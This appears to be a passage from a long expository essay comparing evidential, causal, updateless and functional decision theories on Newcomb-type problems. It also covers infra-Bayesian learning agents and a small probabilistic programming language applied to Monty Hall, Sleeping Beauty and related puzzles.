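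A two-boxer will object that nothing she does today can change the policy the predictor examined yesterday. This is the same dispute as the one over Spohn's argument, and which column she should use depends on how it is resolved.

MacDermott and colleagues also explain how an agent could estimate these numbers. To condition, she can watch similar people choose and record what they get. To intervene on the act, she needs an experiment that assigns acts at random, in a way the predictor could not foresee. To intervene on the policy, she needs an experiment that assigns policies instead.

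### When both boxes are transparent

In the ordinary problem, the agent observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so a policy is little more than an act chosen early. In the transparent version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Drescher (2006), she can see into both boxes. The predictor has put the million in the second box only if it forecast that she would take that box alone *upon seeing it full*. She sees the million there and must decide whether to take the $1,000 as well.

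The words in italics keep the problem consistent. If the predictor simply forecast her act, she could adopt the policy of taking one box if and only if the million is missing, and the forecast would always be wrong. The forecast would depend on her act while her act depended on the forecast she had seen, and causal graphs cannot contain such loops. MacDermott and colleagues attribute one remedy, banning such policies, to Meacham. Their own remedy is to let accurate forecasts depend on the policy and never on the act, so that the arrows run from policy to forecast to act.

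She has four policies. Suppose that the predictor is right with probability 0.9 about what she would do if she saw a full box.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Chance that it is full | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | 0.9 | $900,000 |
| Take one | Take both | 0.9 | $900,100 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.1 | $101,000 |
| Take both | Take one | 0.1 | $100,100 |

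The best policy is to take one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. Yet an agent who can see the million gets $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and only $1,000,000 by following that policy. (With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, MacDermott and colleagues calculate expected payoffs of $990,010 for the best policy and $11,000 for always taking both.)

They classify theories by operation and by target. An *updateful* theory evaluates the act given what the agent has observed. An *updateless* theory evaluates the policy without conditioning on the observation. With U for the payoff, two operations and two targets give four formulas:

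EDT: E(U | act, observation)

CDT: E(U | do(act), observation)

Updateless EDT: E(U | policy)

Updateless CDT: E(U | do(policy))

When the agent sees the full box, they recommend the following:

| | The act, given the observation | The policy, without the observation |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on | EDT: take both | Updateless EDT: take one |
| Intervening on | CDT: take both | Updateless CDT: take one |

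In this problem the answer depends on the target and is the same under either operation. EDT agrees with CDT because the agent already knows what is in the box, so her act can't be evidence about it. An updateless theory has to change both the target and the treatment of the observation. If the agent compared policies while taking it as given that the box is full, the policy of taking both would pay $1,000 more.

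Yudkowsky and Soares defend leaving the $1,000 by comparing the problem to Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver cannot enforce the payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so she won't pay if she follows either EDT or CDT. The driver foresees this and leaves her behind. Paying in the city corresponds to leaving the $1,000 beside a full box, but many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes.

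Followers of EDT and CDT would bind themselves to one-boxing if they had the chance before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act as though one had. Some causal theorists, including Joyce, reject this step and accept that the best commitment beforehand can differ from the best act later. Their position is consistent, and it is attractive when the box is full, because the agent already has everything the policy was supposed to secure. The hitchhiker is the more persuasive case for updatelessness, though Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that its moral overtones may affect people's intuitions.

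### Why EDT has two answers to the transparent problem

Di Lavore and Román reach a different result for EDT. In their calculus, which they draw as string diagrams, EDT takes one box in the transparent Newcomb problem, a result they call perhaps surprising. The two papers use different calculations.

In Di Lavore and Román's model, the agent sees the prediction before acting, and a constraint requires the act and the prediction to match. Di Lavore and Román evaluate an act by conditioning on the constraint and the act, then averaging the utility over the remaining possibilities. They do not condition on which prediction the agent saw. Yudkowsky and Soares include the observation in EDT's formula, so their agent conditions on seeing the full box before comparing her options.

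We can follow both calculations by relaxing the constraint so that act and prediction match 90% of the time.

| State | Probability | Given one-boxing | Given a full box, then one-boxing | Given a full box, then two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

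If the agent conditions on the act alone, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000, as in the ordinary problem. If she has already conditioned on seeing that the box is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 and two-boxing $1,001,000. Conditioning on two events gives the same probabilities in either order, so the ranking depends only on whether she compares her acts before or after she takes account of what she sees.

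Requiring the act to match the prediction exactly would hide the disagreement. In Di Lavore and Román's code for the ordinary problem, the two always agree. If the transparent version keeps that requirement, two-boxing has probability zero once the agent sees a full box. Yudkowsky and Soares's version of EDT ignores acts of probability zero, so even it would take one box, because no other act would be left to consider.

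EDT normally conditions on everything the agent knows, so Yudkowsky and Soares seem right about an agent who is looking at a million dollars. Di Lavore and Román calculate how good it would be to learn that someone in this situation had taken one box, without learning what she saw. Their calculation is close to updateless EDT, but it ranks single acts, whereas a policy can also specify taking both boxes when the second is empty.

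### Functional decision theory

Choosing a policy does not by itself help a causal theorist in the Prisoner's Dilemma between two copies that run the same source code. Each copy gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. MacDermott and colleagues point out that "intervening on my policy" then has two readings. On the physical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles into on only one machine. The code is a common cause of both policies, and the intervention cuts one of them off from it, so updateless CDT defects. On the logical reading, the intervention changes what the code compiles into everywhere. The other copy's policy then changes too, so cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1.

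*Functional decision theory* (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares introduced in 2017, uses the logical reading. An agent who follows it treats her decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the world, which both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 though neither affects the other. In their terms, the behaviour of two systems that compute the same function *subjunctively depends* on that function. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent's reasoning depends on her decision function in this way, but a lesion that causes cancer does not, because it computes nothing about her choice.

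With P for the agent's probabilities, G for a graph that shows logical as well as causal dependence, and x for what she has observed, the theory selects the act *a* with the highest value of

E(U | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

CDT would intervene on the physical act and condition on x. In FDT, x only determines which output the agent sets. Facing two transparent boxes, she sets her function's output for the input "the second box is full". The forecast depends on that output, so under the supposition of one-boxing the box is full with probability 0.9, and under the supposition of two-boxing with probability 0.1. She leaves the $1,000, even though she can see the million. (MacDermott and colleagues simplify the theory by having it choose the whole policy at once.)

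In the ordinary Newcomb problem, FDT gives the same values as EDT: $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. In the smoking lesion example, supposing an output does not change the chance that the agent has the gene, so smoking is worth −499 and abstaining −500, as under CDT. An agent who follows FDT therefore takes one box and smokes. Unlike Neal's participant, she does not have to wonder whether she is the simulation, because she sets the output for both copies.

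Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she should not switch to taking both boxes at the last moment, even though she is almost certain that she will take one box and that the million is therefore there. They say she can only evaluate two-boxing by supposing that her function had a different output, and under that supposition the opaque box is probably empty.

That supposition is also the theory's main difficulty. If a function outputs "one box" for a given input, it does so necessarily. Supposing that it outputs "both boxes" is therefore supposing something impossible, like a different answer to the sum. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible antecedent a *counterpossible*. Lewis's account of similarity between worlds cannot help here because no possible world makes the antecedent true. His account therefore counts every such conditional as true, including both "the box would be full"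 and "the box would be empty". Logicians are still proposing alternatives, including the one in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026).

Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback compared with CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of this supposition. Instead of defining it directly, they assume that the agent already has the graph G, but they do not know how she could construct it. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's epistemic problem. An experimenter can assign acts or policies at random, but nobody knows how to make a fixed computation give a different result everywhere and then observe what follows.

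Yudkowsky and Soares find that the agent cannot avoid the impossibility by asking what would happen if she used a *different* function, even though people could have used other methods. The predictor has modelled the function she actually uses, so she would also have to imagine that the predictor's model of that function gave the other function's answers, which is impossible in the same way.

They reply that the difficulty is technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is usually impossible. An agent also doesn't need a general theory. She only has to work out how someone's forecast of her choice would differ if she chose differently, and people already do that fairly well.

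The comparison with mathematicians is fair up to a point, because a deliberating agent doesn't yet know her function's output either. But the comparison doesn't determine how much else would change if that output were different. If her opponent's code differs from hers by one line, or the predictor uses only a rough sketch of her reasoning, applying FDT requires knowing whether their outputs would change with hers. A hand-drawn graph only records someone's answer. This gap is more serious than the corresponding one in CDT, where an experiment can often settle which arrows to draw.

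MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute. It requires only observed correlations between policies and results, and it recommends taking one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem and cooperating with the copy. They think it differs from FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, and they note that philosophers question whether such cases are well defined.

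### Conditioning on the next act or on the whole policy

Everitt and colleagues define two versions of EDT for an agent who acts repeatedly. Both predict the next observation from the history so far and the next act, but one also conditions on the acts that the agent's policy prescribes for later.

One example replaces the lesion with a parasite that makes people fond of cats. Half the population has it. An agent can see a doctor, who cures the infection but lowers her utility by 4. If she doesn't see the doctor, she has a 0.2 chance of meeting a kitten if infected and is certain to meet one if healthy. An agent who meets a kitten strokes it with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Stroking it adds 1 to her utility, and leaving an infection untreated subtracts 10.

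Under either version, an agent who meets a kitten should leave it alone, because stroking it would be bad news about her health. The versions differ over the doctor. Among agents who skip the doctor, 40% fall ill without meeting a kitten and 60% meet one. Of those who meet a kitten and leave it alone, 1 in 21 is infected. Conditioning on the next act therefore values skipping the doctor at

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3,

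which is worse than the doctor's −4. Conditioning on the whole policy, Everitt and colleagues get about −3.5, so the agent stays at home. She counts her plan to ignore kittens as evidence that she is healthy, before she has met one.

The figure of −3.5 depends on an odd second choice in the model. An agent who falls ill without meeting a kitten still makes this choice, though it has no effect, and each option has a probability of 1/2. Conditioning on the policy includes the idle choice, so it halves the weight of these sick agents. If we remove that choice, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and both versions recommend treatment.

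"Conditioning on a policy" is ambiguous. Everitt and colleagues condition on the event that the agent's actual acts match the policy, and an agent who never meets a kitten matches it trivially. A mechanised graph would let the agent condition on the policy node, which describes what she would do with a kitten whether or not she meets one. If 20% of infected agents and 80% of healthy agents are disposed to leave kittens alone, an agent with this disposition has a 0.2 chance of infection, and skipping the doctor is worth −2. This calculation fits their explanation of the example better than their formula does.

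Newcomb's problem with an optional look into the opaque box gives a cleaner comparison. Everitt and colleagues assume that the box is equally likely to be full or empty beforehand. They use a predictor with 99% accuracy, but their formulas give these values at R = 0.9:

| Plan | EDT, next act | EDT, whole policy | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | $500,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
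| Look, then take both | $501,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | $900,000 | $900,000 | $500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | $101,000 | $101,000 | $501,000 |

If the agent conditions only on her next act, choosing to look gives her no evidence about the contents, so the first two plans are worth about half a million. If she conditions on her whole policy, planning to take one box is already evidence that the million is there, and looking does not lower the plan's value. But once she has looked, she will prefer both boxes whatever she saw. Everitt and colleagues accept only plans that the agent will still want to follow at every step, which excludes "look, then take one box". Both versions of EDT therefore recommend taking one box without looking. An updateless agent would not reconsider after looking, so she has no need to avoid the information.

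The causal version does not split into an act form and a policy form. Intervening on later acts deletes the factors that connect them to the hidden state, so those acts are no evidence about the next observation. Everitt and colleagues prove that the next observation has the same probability whether the agent intervenes on her next act or on every act the policy prescribes. This result is consistent with updateless CDT, because Everitt and colleagues intervene on each act separately, while an updateless agent intervenes on a node that has an arrow to the prediction.

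A follower of sequential CDT can still change the prediction by acting early. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, she can pay $300,000 for a contract that makes her pay another $2,000 if she takes both boxes. If she signs before the prediction, the predictor will forecast one-boxing, and she will get $700,000 after the fee. She expects $501,000 from refusing the contract and taking both boxes, so she signs. A follower of EDT expects $900,000 without the contract, so she refuses it.

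### Imposing a theory on a population

EDT and CDT each rank acts by their own standard, so neither standard is a fair way to choose between the theories. Sjölander proposes comparing them by the average payoff that would result if everyone were made to follow each one. A policymaker who could bring this about, through education or regulation, would want to know that average. Making everyone follow a theory means intervening on the variable for the agent's decision theory, which is upstream of her act.

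In the standard case, the average payoff under a theory is

1,000 × P(takes both) + 1,000,000 × (1 − P(forecast is "both")).

Under CDT everyone takes both boxes, and under EDT everyone takes one. Let Δ be the amount by which imposing CDT instead of EDT raises the probability that the forecast is "both". Subtracting EDT's average from CDT's gives

1,000 − 1,000,000 × Δ.

CDT therefore does better if Δ is below 0.001, the ratio of the small sum to the large one. It comes out $1,000 ahead if Δ = 0 and $999,000 behind if Δ = 1.

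Δ depends on what the predictor responds to, which R does not measure. Accuracy alone therefore does not determine Δ. Neal's predictor, which used church and library records, could be right 80% of the time without detecting any change in how people reason. If a policymaker taught the whole town EDT, the forecasts would not change, and everyone would give up $1,000 for nothing. If the predictor instead examines each person's reasoning and is right 90% of the time under either theory, Δ is 0.8, and EDT's expected payoff is $799,000 higher.

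The result requires that followers of each theory have correct models of the quantities they must calculate under it, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to favour taking one box. It also requires that theories recommending the same act to everyone lead to the same forecasts, so followers of one cannot be harder to predict than followers of another.

Sjölander's personal decision theory, in which each agent maximises her own expected payoff, can do better than CDT on this measure. Suppose that smoking suits 60% of people and not the other 40%, and that each person gets a payoff of 1 for doing what suits her and 0 for doing the opposite. If everyone follows CDT with a correct model of the population, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory with a correct model of herself, the average is 1. The advantage comes from each agent's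 extra knowledge about herself, which a follower of CDT could also use if she had it.

He proves that, on his measure, personal decision theory does at least as well as any other theory, and CDT does at least as well as EDT. The proof assumes that the models are correct and that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. Newcomb's problem violates the second assumption when the predictor can detect people's theories, because the theory then also affects the payoff through the forecast. In that case, personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes and does exactly as well as CDT.

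The measure covers a single choice between two options by people who do not interact. Sjölander shows that a theory that randomises can sometimes beat both EDT and CDT. For example, if people who take both boxes with probability p get the forecast "both" with probability p², the best value of p is 0.0005, which is worth 25 cents more than always taking one box.

A larger omission is that the policymaker acts before the forecast and the agent acts after it. A two-boxer can agree that schools should teach one-boxing when Δ is large, and still hold that a person facing two boxes whose contents are already fixed should take both. Joyce's reply to the argument from commitment applies here too. The measure determines which theory to instil in people, but one-boxers need a further argument to show that someone already facing the boxes should take only one.

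### Learning programs that choose policies

Some researchers have tried to build the choice of a policy into programs that learn from rewards. Such programs usually estimate the value of each act and favour the best. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Bell and colleagues that, in Newcomb-like environments, programs that do this can settle only on ratifiable policies. One-boxing is not ratifiable, so they cannot settle on it.

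*Infra-Bayesianism* is a decision theory for agents whose models of the world are incomplete. The agent uses ordinary probabilities where she has grounds for them. Elsewhere her uncertainty is Knightian, as with the bias of Liell-Cock and Staton's coins, and she keeps a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities. She evaluates each policy by its expected value under the hypothesis in the set that is worst for that policy, and chooses the policy with the highest such value. When an observation rules out some possibilities, she keeps a record of what her policy would have earned in them, so that her later choices stay consistent with her original plan.

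Aryal and colleagues tested a program of this kind on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The program selects a probability p of taking one box. The predictor reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability pR + (1 − p)(1 − R), where R runs from 0.5 to 1. The expected payoff is

10 × (pR + (1 − p)(1 − R)) + (1 − p).

At R = 0.9, always taking one box earns $9 on average, and always taking both earns $2. One-boxing is better when R is above 0.55 and two-boxing when it is below. At exactly 0.55, every value of p earns $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the program consistently chose the best policy. Aryal and colleagues report the same success in Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

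They conclude that the program takes one box for the right reason, unlike EDT. The test is weak evidence for that, because they gave the program the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it nothing to learn and no Knightian uncertainty. Any program that maximised the formula over p would have done the same. One-boxing follows from making the policy the target and telling the program how the forecast depends on it. This is updateless reasoning, and it doesn't require considering the worst case.

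Another of their experiments did involve learning under Knightian uncertainty, but its rewards did not depend on the policy. One lever pays 1 with probability 0.7 and another pays 1 with probability 0.3, and the program has to learn which is which. In "risky" worlds, the better lever also sometimes costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian program does not assign a probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian programs in the table always pull the lever with the highest expected reward. Regret is how much less a program earns, in expectation, than someone who knew the true world could have earned.

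| Share of worlds that are risky | Program | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian program matched a well-informed Bayesian in dangerous worlds and did far better than a badly misinformed one. In mostly safe worlds, its caution made its median regret about a hundred times that of the Bayesian program.

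## A formal language with sampling and observation

Aryal and colleagues gave their program a finished formula for the payoff in Newcomb's problem, so the modelling was over before the program ran. Di Lavore and colleagues designed a small language for that earlier step. The user writes a puzzle down as a list of statements, then works out the answer by hand or on a computer. There are three kinds of statement:

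- A sampling statement, written with an arrow, draws a value for a new variable. The probabilities can depend on variables that already have values.
- OBSERVE states a condition, normally that two values are equal, and deletes every possibility that fails it.
- RETURN names the variables the user wants to know about and drops the others.

Going down the list, the user records the remaining possibilities and their probabilities in a *subdistribution*, an assignment of probabilities that may sum to less than one. An observation lowers the sum by the probability of the cases it rules out. The sum at the end is the *validity*, the probability that every observation would come out as it did. Dividing each probability by the validity, or *normalising*, gives the posterior. If the validity is zero, the observations contradict the rest of the story and there is no posterior.

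Here is Monty Hall, with the player's pick fixed at Middle. Each pair gives the car's position and then the door the host opens.

| Statement | Running state |
|---|---|
| car ← UNIFORM{Left, Middle, Right} | Left 1/3, Middle 1/3, Right 1/3 |
| host ← CASE car OF: Left gives Right; Middle gives Left or Right, 1/2 each; Right gives Left | (Left, Right) 1/3, (Middle, Left) 1/6, (Middle, Right) 1/6, (Right, Left) 1/3 |
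| OBSERVE(host = Left) | (Middle, Left) 1/6, (Right, Left) 1/3 |
| RETURN(car) | Middle 1/6, Right 1/3 |

The validity is 1/2, and the posterior is 1/3 for Middle and 2/3 for Right. For the host who slips, Di Lavore and colleagues leave out the second statement and observe only that the car is not behind Left, which gives Middle and Right 1/2 each. The reporting protocol is on its own line, so a reader who disagrees with the answer can check that line.

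### The sailor's child

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday, wake her on Monday and put her back to sleep. If a fair coin lands tails, they wake her again on Tuesday, after a drug has erased her memory of Monday. Some philosophers say that when she wakes, she should assign probability 1/2 to the coin having landed heads, and others say 1/3.

Di Lavore and colleagues use a stand-in that they trace to Neal's *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). A sailor visits two ports, A and B, and a woman in each wants a child by him. He tosses a fair coin. On tails, he has a child in each port. On heads, he has only one, in whichever port comes first in a guidebook he has never seen. You are his child and live in port A, and you don't know whether he has another. How likely is it that you are his only child?

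| Statement | Running state |
|---|---|
| coin ← UNIFORM{heads, tails} | heads 1/2, tails 1/2 |
| guide ← UNIFORM{A, B} | each of the four pairs 1/4 |
| ports ← the ports where he has a child | heads, A only 1/4; heads, B only 1/4; tails, both 1/2 |
| OBSERVE(A is in ports) | heads, A only 1/4; tails, both 1/2 |
| RETURN(coin) | heads 1/4, tails 1/2 |

Di Lavore and colleagues treat the fact that you exist as an observation like any other. The validity is 3/4, so conditioning on this observation lowers the probability of heads from 1/2 to 1/3.

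A critic could dispute only the fourth line, which records that *there is* a child in port A, although you know that *you are* that child. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if someone had picked you at random from a group of observers. If the group is the sailor's children, the program needs another sampling statement, "me ← UNIFORM(ports)", and the observation becomes "me = A". On heads, the surviving case still has probability 1/4. On tails, the draw picks the child in port A only half the time, so the surviving probability is also 1/4. The probability of heads is therefore 1/2. The disagreement resembles the one over the two-child puzzle, where the answer depended on whether a mixed family always reports its boy.

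Neal rejects the extra draw because its result depends on an arbitrary choice of group. He shows for Beauty that if the group includes many other people's awakenings, the answer goes back to about 1/3. The same happens here if you could have been anyone in the world, because you are then about twice as likely to be the child in port A on tails as on heads. In his view, the choice of group reflects no belief about the world, so it should not affect anyone's belief about the coin.

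The child may also be a poor stand-in for Beauty. Observing a child in port A rules out the possibility that there was none. Waking rules out nothing for Beauty, because she knew that she would wake at least once however the coin landed. David Lewis answers 1/2 for this reason. Neal replies that she should condition on everything she experiences, down to the direction in which a fly is crawling up the wall. An awakening with exactly those details is about twice as likely to occur if she wakes twice.

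He also imagines a prince who sleeps in the same room and wakes on both days however the coin lands. When the prince wakes and finds Beauty awake too, he should assign heads a probability of 1/3, because she was certain to be awake if the coin landed tails but had only an even chance of being awake if it landed heads. Beauty has the same information, so she seems to have no reason to disagree with him.

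Neal's betting argument is weaker. Each time Beauty wakes, she can take a bet that wins $2 on tails and loses $3 on heads. Accepting every time earns 50 cents per experiment on average, though someone who thinks heads and tails equally likely would expect each bet to lose 50 cents. But a defender of 1/2 can say that the policy makes money because she bets twice if the coin lands tails, whatever probability she gives to tails.

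Di Lavore and colleagues hope that a formal language will help people agree on such problems. For the sailor's child, it reduces a long dispute to a choice between two short programs, but both are valid in the language, so it doesn't determine which to choose.

### Newcomb's problem as a program

For Newcomb's problem, Di Lavore and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. They begin with a predictor who is never wrong. Each pair below gives the prediction and then the choice.

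| Statement | Running state |
|---|---|
| prediction ← UNIFORM{one, both} | one 1/2, both 1/2 |
| choice ← UNIFORM{one, both} | each of the four pairs 1/4 |
| OBSERVE(prediction = choice) | (one, one) 1/4, (both, both) 1/4 |
| outcome ← the payoff for each pair | (one, one, $10) 1/4, (both, both, $1) 1/4 |

The program samples the prediction and the choice independently, and only the third statement connects them. To evaluate an act, the user adds an observation that the choice was that act and returns the outcome. One-boxing gives $10 and two-boxing gives $1.

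For a predictor with 80% accuracy, a noisy check replaces the strict one. A new variable, "correctness", is true with probability 4/5 if the prediction matches the choice and 1/5 if it doesn't. The program then observes that "correctness" is true.

| Prediction | Choice | Before the observation | After it | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 1/4 | 1/5 | $10 |
| both | one | 1/4 | 1/20 | $0 |
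| one | both | 1/4 | 1/20 | $11 |
| both | both | 1/4 | 1/5 | $1 |

Given that the agent takes one box, the prediction is right with probability 4/5, so one-boxing is worth 4/5 × $10 = $8. Two-boxing is worth 1/5 × $11 + 4/5 × $1 = $3. One-boxing's lead has fallen from $9 to $5. With the standard amounts and R = 0.9, the same program gives the familiar values of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

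### Testing the noisy check

Those answers depend on the first line, which makes the two predictions equally likely. Newcomb's problem does not require that. The predictor might work in a town where nearly everyone takes one box, and so predict one box most of the time.

Di Lavore and colleagues do not consider other priors, but the calculation is short. Let π be the prior probability that the prediction is "one". After the program observes that "correctness" is true, the chance that the prediction is right about a one-boxer is

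0.8π / (0.8π + 0.2(1 − π)),

and the chance that it is right about a two-boxer is

0.8(1 − π) / (0.8(1 − π) + 0.2π).

The prior on the agent's choice cancels out of both probabilities. At π = 0.9, they are 0.72/0.74 (about 97%) and 0.08/0.26 (about 31%).

| Prior on predicting "one" | Right about one-boxers | Right about two-boxers | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
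| 0.5 | 80% | 80% | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| 0.9 | 97% | 31% | $9.73 | $7.92 |
| 0.98 | 99.5% | 7.5% | $9.95 | $10.25 |

In the last row, even someone who conditions on the act should take both boxes. The ranking reverses when π passes about 0.97. Yet if the two choices start out equally likely, the predictor's overall success rate is 80% in all three rows. Levi noticed this ambiguity in "highly accurate". The noisy check uses the wrong sense for Newcomb's problem, which requires the predictor to be equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers.

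When the choice has a uniform prior, the program is equivalent to one that samples the prediction first and then has the agent match it 80% of the time. So 80% of the people predicted to take one box do so. This doesn't mean that 80% of the people who take one box were predicted to, just as the share of sick people who test positive differs from the share of positive tests that come from sick people. If the choice has a 0.9 prior on one-boxing as well, even the overall success rate rises to about 95%.

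The repair is to sample the prediction from the choice:

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| choice ← any prior over {one, both} | Gives each act some positive probability |
| prediction ← CASE choice OF: one gives one 4/5, both 1/5; both gives both 4/5, one 1/5 | Makes the prediction right 80% of the time for each act |

Now one-boxing is worth $8 and two-boxing $3 whatever the prior on the choice. This is the factorisation P(choice) × P(prediction | choice) from Wolpert and Benford's first game. The user no longer sets a prior on the prediction, because the two lines determine it. With a 0.9 prior on one-boxing, for example, the predictor forecasts one-boxing 74% of the time.

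Di Lavore and Román model Death in Damascus differently. They sample the merchant's type, which is to always flee, always stay or toss a coin, and let both the merchant's movements and Death's depend on it. A merchant who tosses a coin that Death cannot predict survives half the time and the other two types never survive, so EDT recommends tossing the coin. This model is closer to the story because it includes the merchant's disposition, which Death responds to.

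None of this affects the published results for Newcomb's problem. The noisy check is correct for uniform priors, and the strict check works with any priors that give every prediction and act nonzero probability. But someone who copied the noisy program and replaced the uniform priors with realistic frequencies would be modelling a different problem without noticing.

### Copying, discarding and comparing

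The language is a way to write *string diagrams* as text. In these diagrams, boxes represent processes and wires carry values between them. Each sampling statement is a box, and each variable is a wire. There are also three operations on wires. Copying sends a value along two wires, discarding ends a wire, and comparing joins two wires into one but fails unless they carry the same value. An OBSERVE statement performs a comparison, and RETURN discards every variable it doesn't return.

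If you toss a fair coin once and copy the result, the two copies always match, but if you toss it twice, the results match only half the time. *Partial Markov Categories* (Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński, 2025) uses comparisons like this, about copying and discarding, to distinguish several kinds of process.

| Kind of process | Is running it twice the same as running it once and copying the result? | Is running it and discarding the result the same as not running it? |
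|---|---|---|
| Ordinary function, such as doubling a number | Yes | Yes |
| Partial function, such as dividing by a number that may be zero | Yes | No, because it may fail |
| Random process, such as a coin toss | No | Yes |
| Random process with observations | No | No |

A *Markov category*, as they use the term, is a system of processes in which every process meets the condition in the last column and every joint distribution splits into the distribution of one variable and a conditional distribution for the other. Such a system can describe the host choosing a door but not the player observing that he opened Left, because an observation can fail. If we ran the Monty Hall program and discarded its answer, half the probability would still be missing. In 2023, Di Lavore and Román therefore introduced *partial Markov categories*, which keep the splitting but allow failure. A partial Markov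 category that also has a comparison operation is called *discrete*.

Bayes' rule then becomes a theorem about diagrams. Suppose p is a prior over some hidden value x, and f is a process that produces a visible value y from x. There is a reverse process b, which takes y and gives probabilities for x. The theorem states that running p, then f, and then observing a definite y is the same as feeding y into b, apart from a constant factor. In terms of probabilities,

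p(x) × f(y | x) = b(x | y) × Σ p(x′) × f(y | x′),

where the sum runs over every possible hidden value x′. The left-hand side is what the program has left after OBSERVE, and the sum is the validity. In the Monty Hall program, these are 1/6 (for Middle) and 1/2.

The proof uses only the rules for copying, discarding and comparing, so the theorem also holds for processes without probabilities. For example, if f only lists the possible outcomes of each x, observing y leaves exactly those values of x that were already possible and could have produced y.

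There are two standard rules for updating on evidence that is uncertain rather than a definite value. Pearl's rule weights each possibility by how strongly the evidence supports it and then normalises. Jeffrey's rule starts from new probabilities for the visible value and works back to the hidden one. *Partial Markov Categories* proves that the two rules agree when the observation is definite.

The noisy check in the Newcomb program follows Pearl's rule, since it weights a match by 4/5 and a mismatch by 1/5. Jeffrey's rule would instead set the probability of a match to 0.8, so the predictor's overall success rate would be 80% whatever the priors are. The encoding would still be flawed, because the predictor's accuracy could differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. If the prediction and the choice both have a 0.9 prior on "one", Jeffrey's rule makes the predictor right about 89% of one-boxers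 and only 9% of two-boxers.

Di Lavore, Román and colleagues (2025) show in *Order in Partial Markov Categories* that, under suitable assumptions, updating on evidence by Pearl's rule never makes that evidence less probable. For example, with uniform priors, "correctness" has a 0.5 chance of being true before the update. After it, a second flag of the same kind would be true with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

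### What the theory guarantees

Di Lavore and colleagues prove that their language is sound and complete for systems of processes with copying, discarding and comparing. *Soundness* means that rewriting a program by the language's rules never changes its meaning in any such system. *Completeness* means that if two programs have the same meaning in every such system, the rules are enough to turn one into the other.

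The completeness result covers only what all these systems have in common, so it leaves out facts specific to probability. For instance, in subdistributions, tossing a fair coin and then swapping heads and tails is equivalent to just tossing it, but this does not follow from the rules, which contain nothing about the number 1/2. Di Lavore and colleagues could add rules for averaging probabilities, but they point out that this would exclude many other models, including those for continuous quantities.

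A plain equality check doesn't work for observing exact values of continuous quantities. If temperature varies continuously, a thermometer reading of exactly 20 degrees has probability zero, so the check removes all the probability and leaves nothing to normalise. *Partial Markov Categories* avoids this by adding a separate operation for observing definite values, and computes the results from conditional distributions in the original system.

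Subdistributions are only one way to represent failure. *Partializations of Markov categories* (Shah Mohammed, 2025) studies processes that are defined on some inputs and undefined on others, but never lose part of their probability. In this framework, if a random step might fail the check that follows it, the combination of the two is undefined. The Monty Hall program needs subdistributions because the host might have opened Right, and the program must keep the half of the probability in which he didn't.

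Soundness and completeness have no bearing on whether a program matches its story. The two encodings of the 80% predictor are equally correct as programs, and so are the two versions of the sailor's child.

### Why an equality check has no direction

OBSERVE obeys three rules. We can swap the two sides of an observed equation. Once a program has observed that x = y, later statements can use either variable in place of the other. Observing that a value equals itself does nothing. Another rule lets us swap two neighbouring statements if neither uses the other's result. In the Newcomb program, we can therefore put the choice before the prediction, or write "choice = prediction" in the check, and it is still the same program under the rules of the language. The program does not represent the order of events in the story, where the prediction comes before the choice.

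An observation can therefore change the probability of an earlier event. In the three prisoners problem, the check applies to the warden's answer but alters the probabilities of the governor's decision. Di Lavore, Román and Sobociński call this a kind of "action at a distance". Although the warden's words did not affect the pardon, the probabilities change because the check discards the cases that are inconsistent with what the prisoner heard, and those cases had a different mix of pardons from the remaining ones.

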